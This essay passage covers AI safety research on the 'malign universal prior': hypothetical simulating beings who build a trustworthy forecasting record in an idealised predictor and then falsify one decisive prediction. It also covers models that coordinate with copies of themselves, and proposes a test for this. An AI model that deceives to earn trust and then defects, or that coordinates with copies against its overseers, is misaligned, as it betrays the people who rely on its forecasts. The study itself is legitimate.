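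If these beings wanted influence elsewhere, they could simulate other universes and look for people who base important decisions on such forecasts. They would write correct predictions where a short program would be likely to read them. Once their program had built up a good record, they would falsify a prediction at a moment that mattered to them.

This works only if their program has enough weight compared with the honest one. A program that simulates our universe also needs many bits to specify which sensor produced the data. The beings' program can omit part of this specification, because they target only important decisions made with this particular prior. If their program were 20 bits shorter than the honest one, it would have about a million times the weight.

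The mathematical guarantee that critics cite limits the ideal predictor's errors but still leaves room for serious ones. The predictor's total excess error, measured by the logarithmic penalty in bits, can't exceed the length of the best program, so with enough data, any program that keeps predicting wrongly will lose its influence. But if the best program is 1,000 bits long, the predictor could still make a hundred forecasts that each give the actual outcome about a thousandth of the probability it should have, and beings who waited for the decisive moment might need only one such forecast.

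Another objection is that the beings could not find out which part of their universe the program reads, or whether a given change there would produce a 0 or a 1. Defenders reply that the beings could try many likely places at once. Only a tiny fraction of these attempts would have to succeed, because an honest program is also unlikely to read the right sensor. This reply seems to me the weakest part of the argument, since it relies on comparing two tiny fractions that nobody can calculate.

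The beings also need a great deal of computing power. In *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument*, the blogger nostalgebraist notes that they would have to understand the prior well enough to control its forecasts, with much less power than it takes to use it. A commenter replied that such gaps are common because algorithms for the same problem differ enormously in efficiency. Xu considers two defences that would make the beings' task harder. People could penalise slow programs as well as long ones, or randomly choose the programming language used to measure program length, so that nobody can predict which version of the prior they will use.

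Cole Wyeth, long a sceptic of Christiano's argument, partly accepted it in *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument* (2025). The ideal predictor does not assume that it is running on a computer inside the world it predicts. For all it assumes, its data could as easily have come from the interior of a star. Data from a machine that intelligent beings built are therefore surprising, and the hypothesis that such beings selected the machine becomes more probable because it explains them. Still, Wyeth lists many conditions that would have to hold. The other universe must be simple, produce life fairly early, have vast computing power and contain beings who care a great deal about influencing other universes. Wyeth guesses that the prior is probably not malign in practice.

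Nobody can run the ideal predictor. Its prior is not computable and depends on an arbitrary choice of machine, as Neth (2022) notes in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*. Any real approximation has to limit its running time, so it cannot simulate a universe until life evolves.

Vanessa Kosoy argues in a review of Xu's post that the problem doesn't depend on these details. Kosoy thinks a system is vulnerable if it favours simple explanations, tries to explain its own observations, and reasons well enough to work out which civilisations might be simulating it. David Matolcsi, in *“The Solomonoff Prior is Malign” is a special case of a simpler argument*, also thinks the Solomonoff prior is not essential. A commenter replying to Kosoy doubted that such abstract reasoning would override concrete motives, arguing that no theory about simulators would persuade most people to stab their relatives.

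The argument is unlikely to apply to a network trained to forecast bank failures, which would have to think of the possibility that someone is simulating it, give that possibility substantial probability and change its forecasts accordingly. The argument is more relevant to designs that use an ideal posterior as their standard of safety. LawZero's theorem compares the trained predictor with such a posterior, so it would offer no protection if hypotheses of this kind swayed the posterior itself. A commenter on Wyeth's post observed that a better decision theory would not help either, because a system chooses its actions based on its beliefs, and here someone has manipulated those beliefs.

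### What correlation requires of a system

A correlation between two systems can change what one of them prints only if that system prefers some outcome beyond its own answer and compares possible answers by what it expects to accompany each one. It must also represent the other system as computing the same thing, and count that match in the comparison. Two thermometers in the same room agree, but neither chooses its reading to influence the people looking at the other. Legg's passive program doesn't compare answers, so having many copies of it would give it no reason to change its forecasts.

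A system that already has goals might start taking such matches into account without anyone intending it. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) describes agents that predict themselves and their environment with one joint model. They treat their own deliberation as evidence about agents that seem to deliberate similarly, which leads them to cooperate with a twin. Their deliberation is evidence about the twin because the twin is doing the same calculation. Ortega and colleagues' gambling models, by contrast, mistakenly treated their own choices as evidence about the machine.

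Engineers could test whether a model aims at the consequences of a copy's answer. They could tell the model that its own answer will be deleted while a copy's answer to the same question is published, and then vary what publication would do. The correct answer should stay the same throughout, as it would if the question were whether a bank's accounts for last year balance. If the model's answer changed with the consequences of the copy's answer, sealing the model would not have stopped it from aiming at those consequences.
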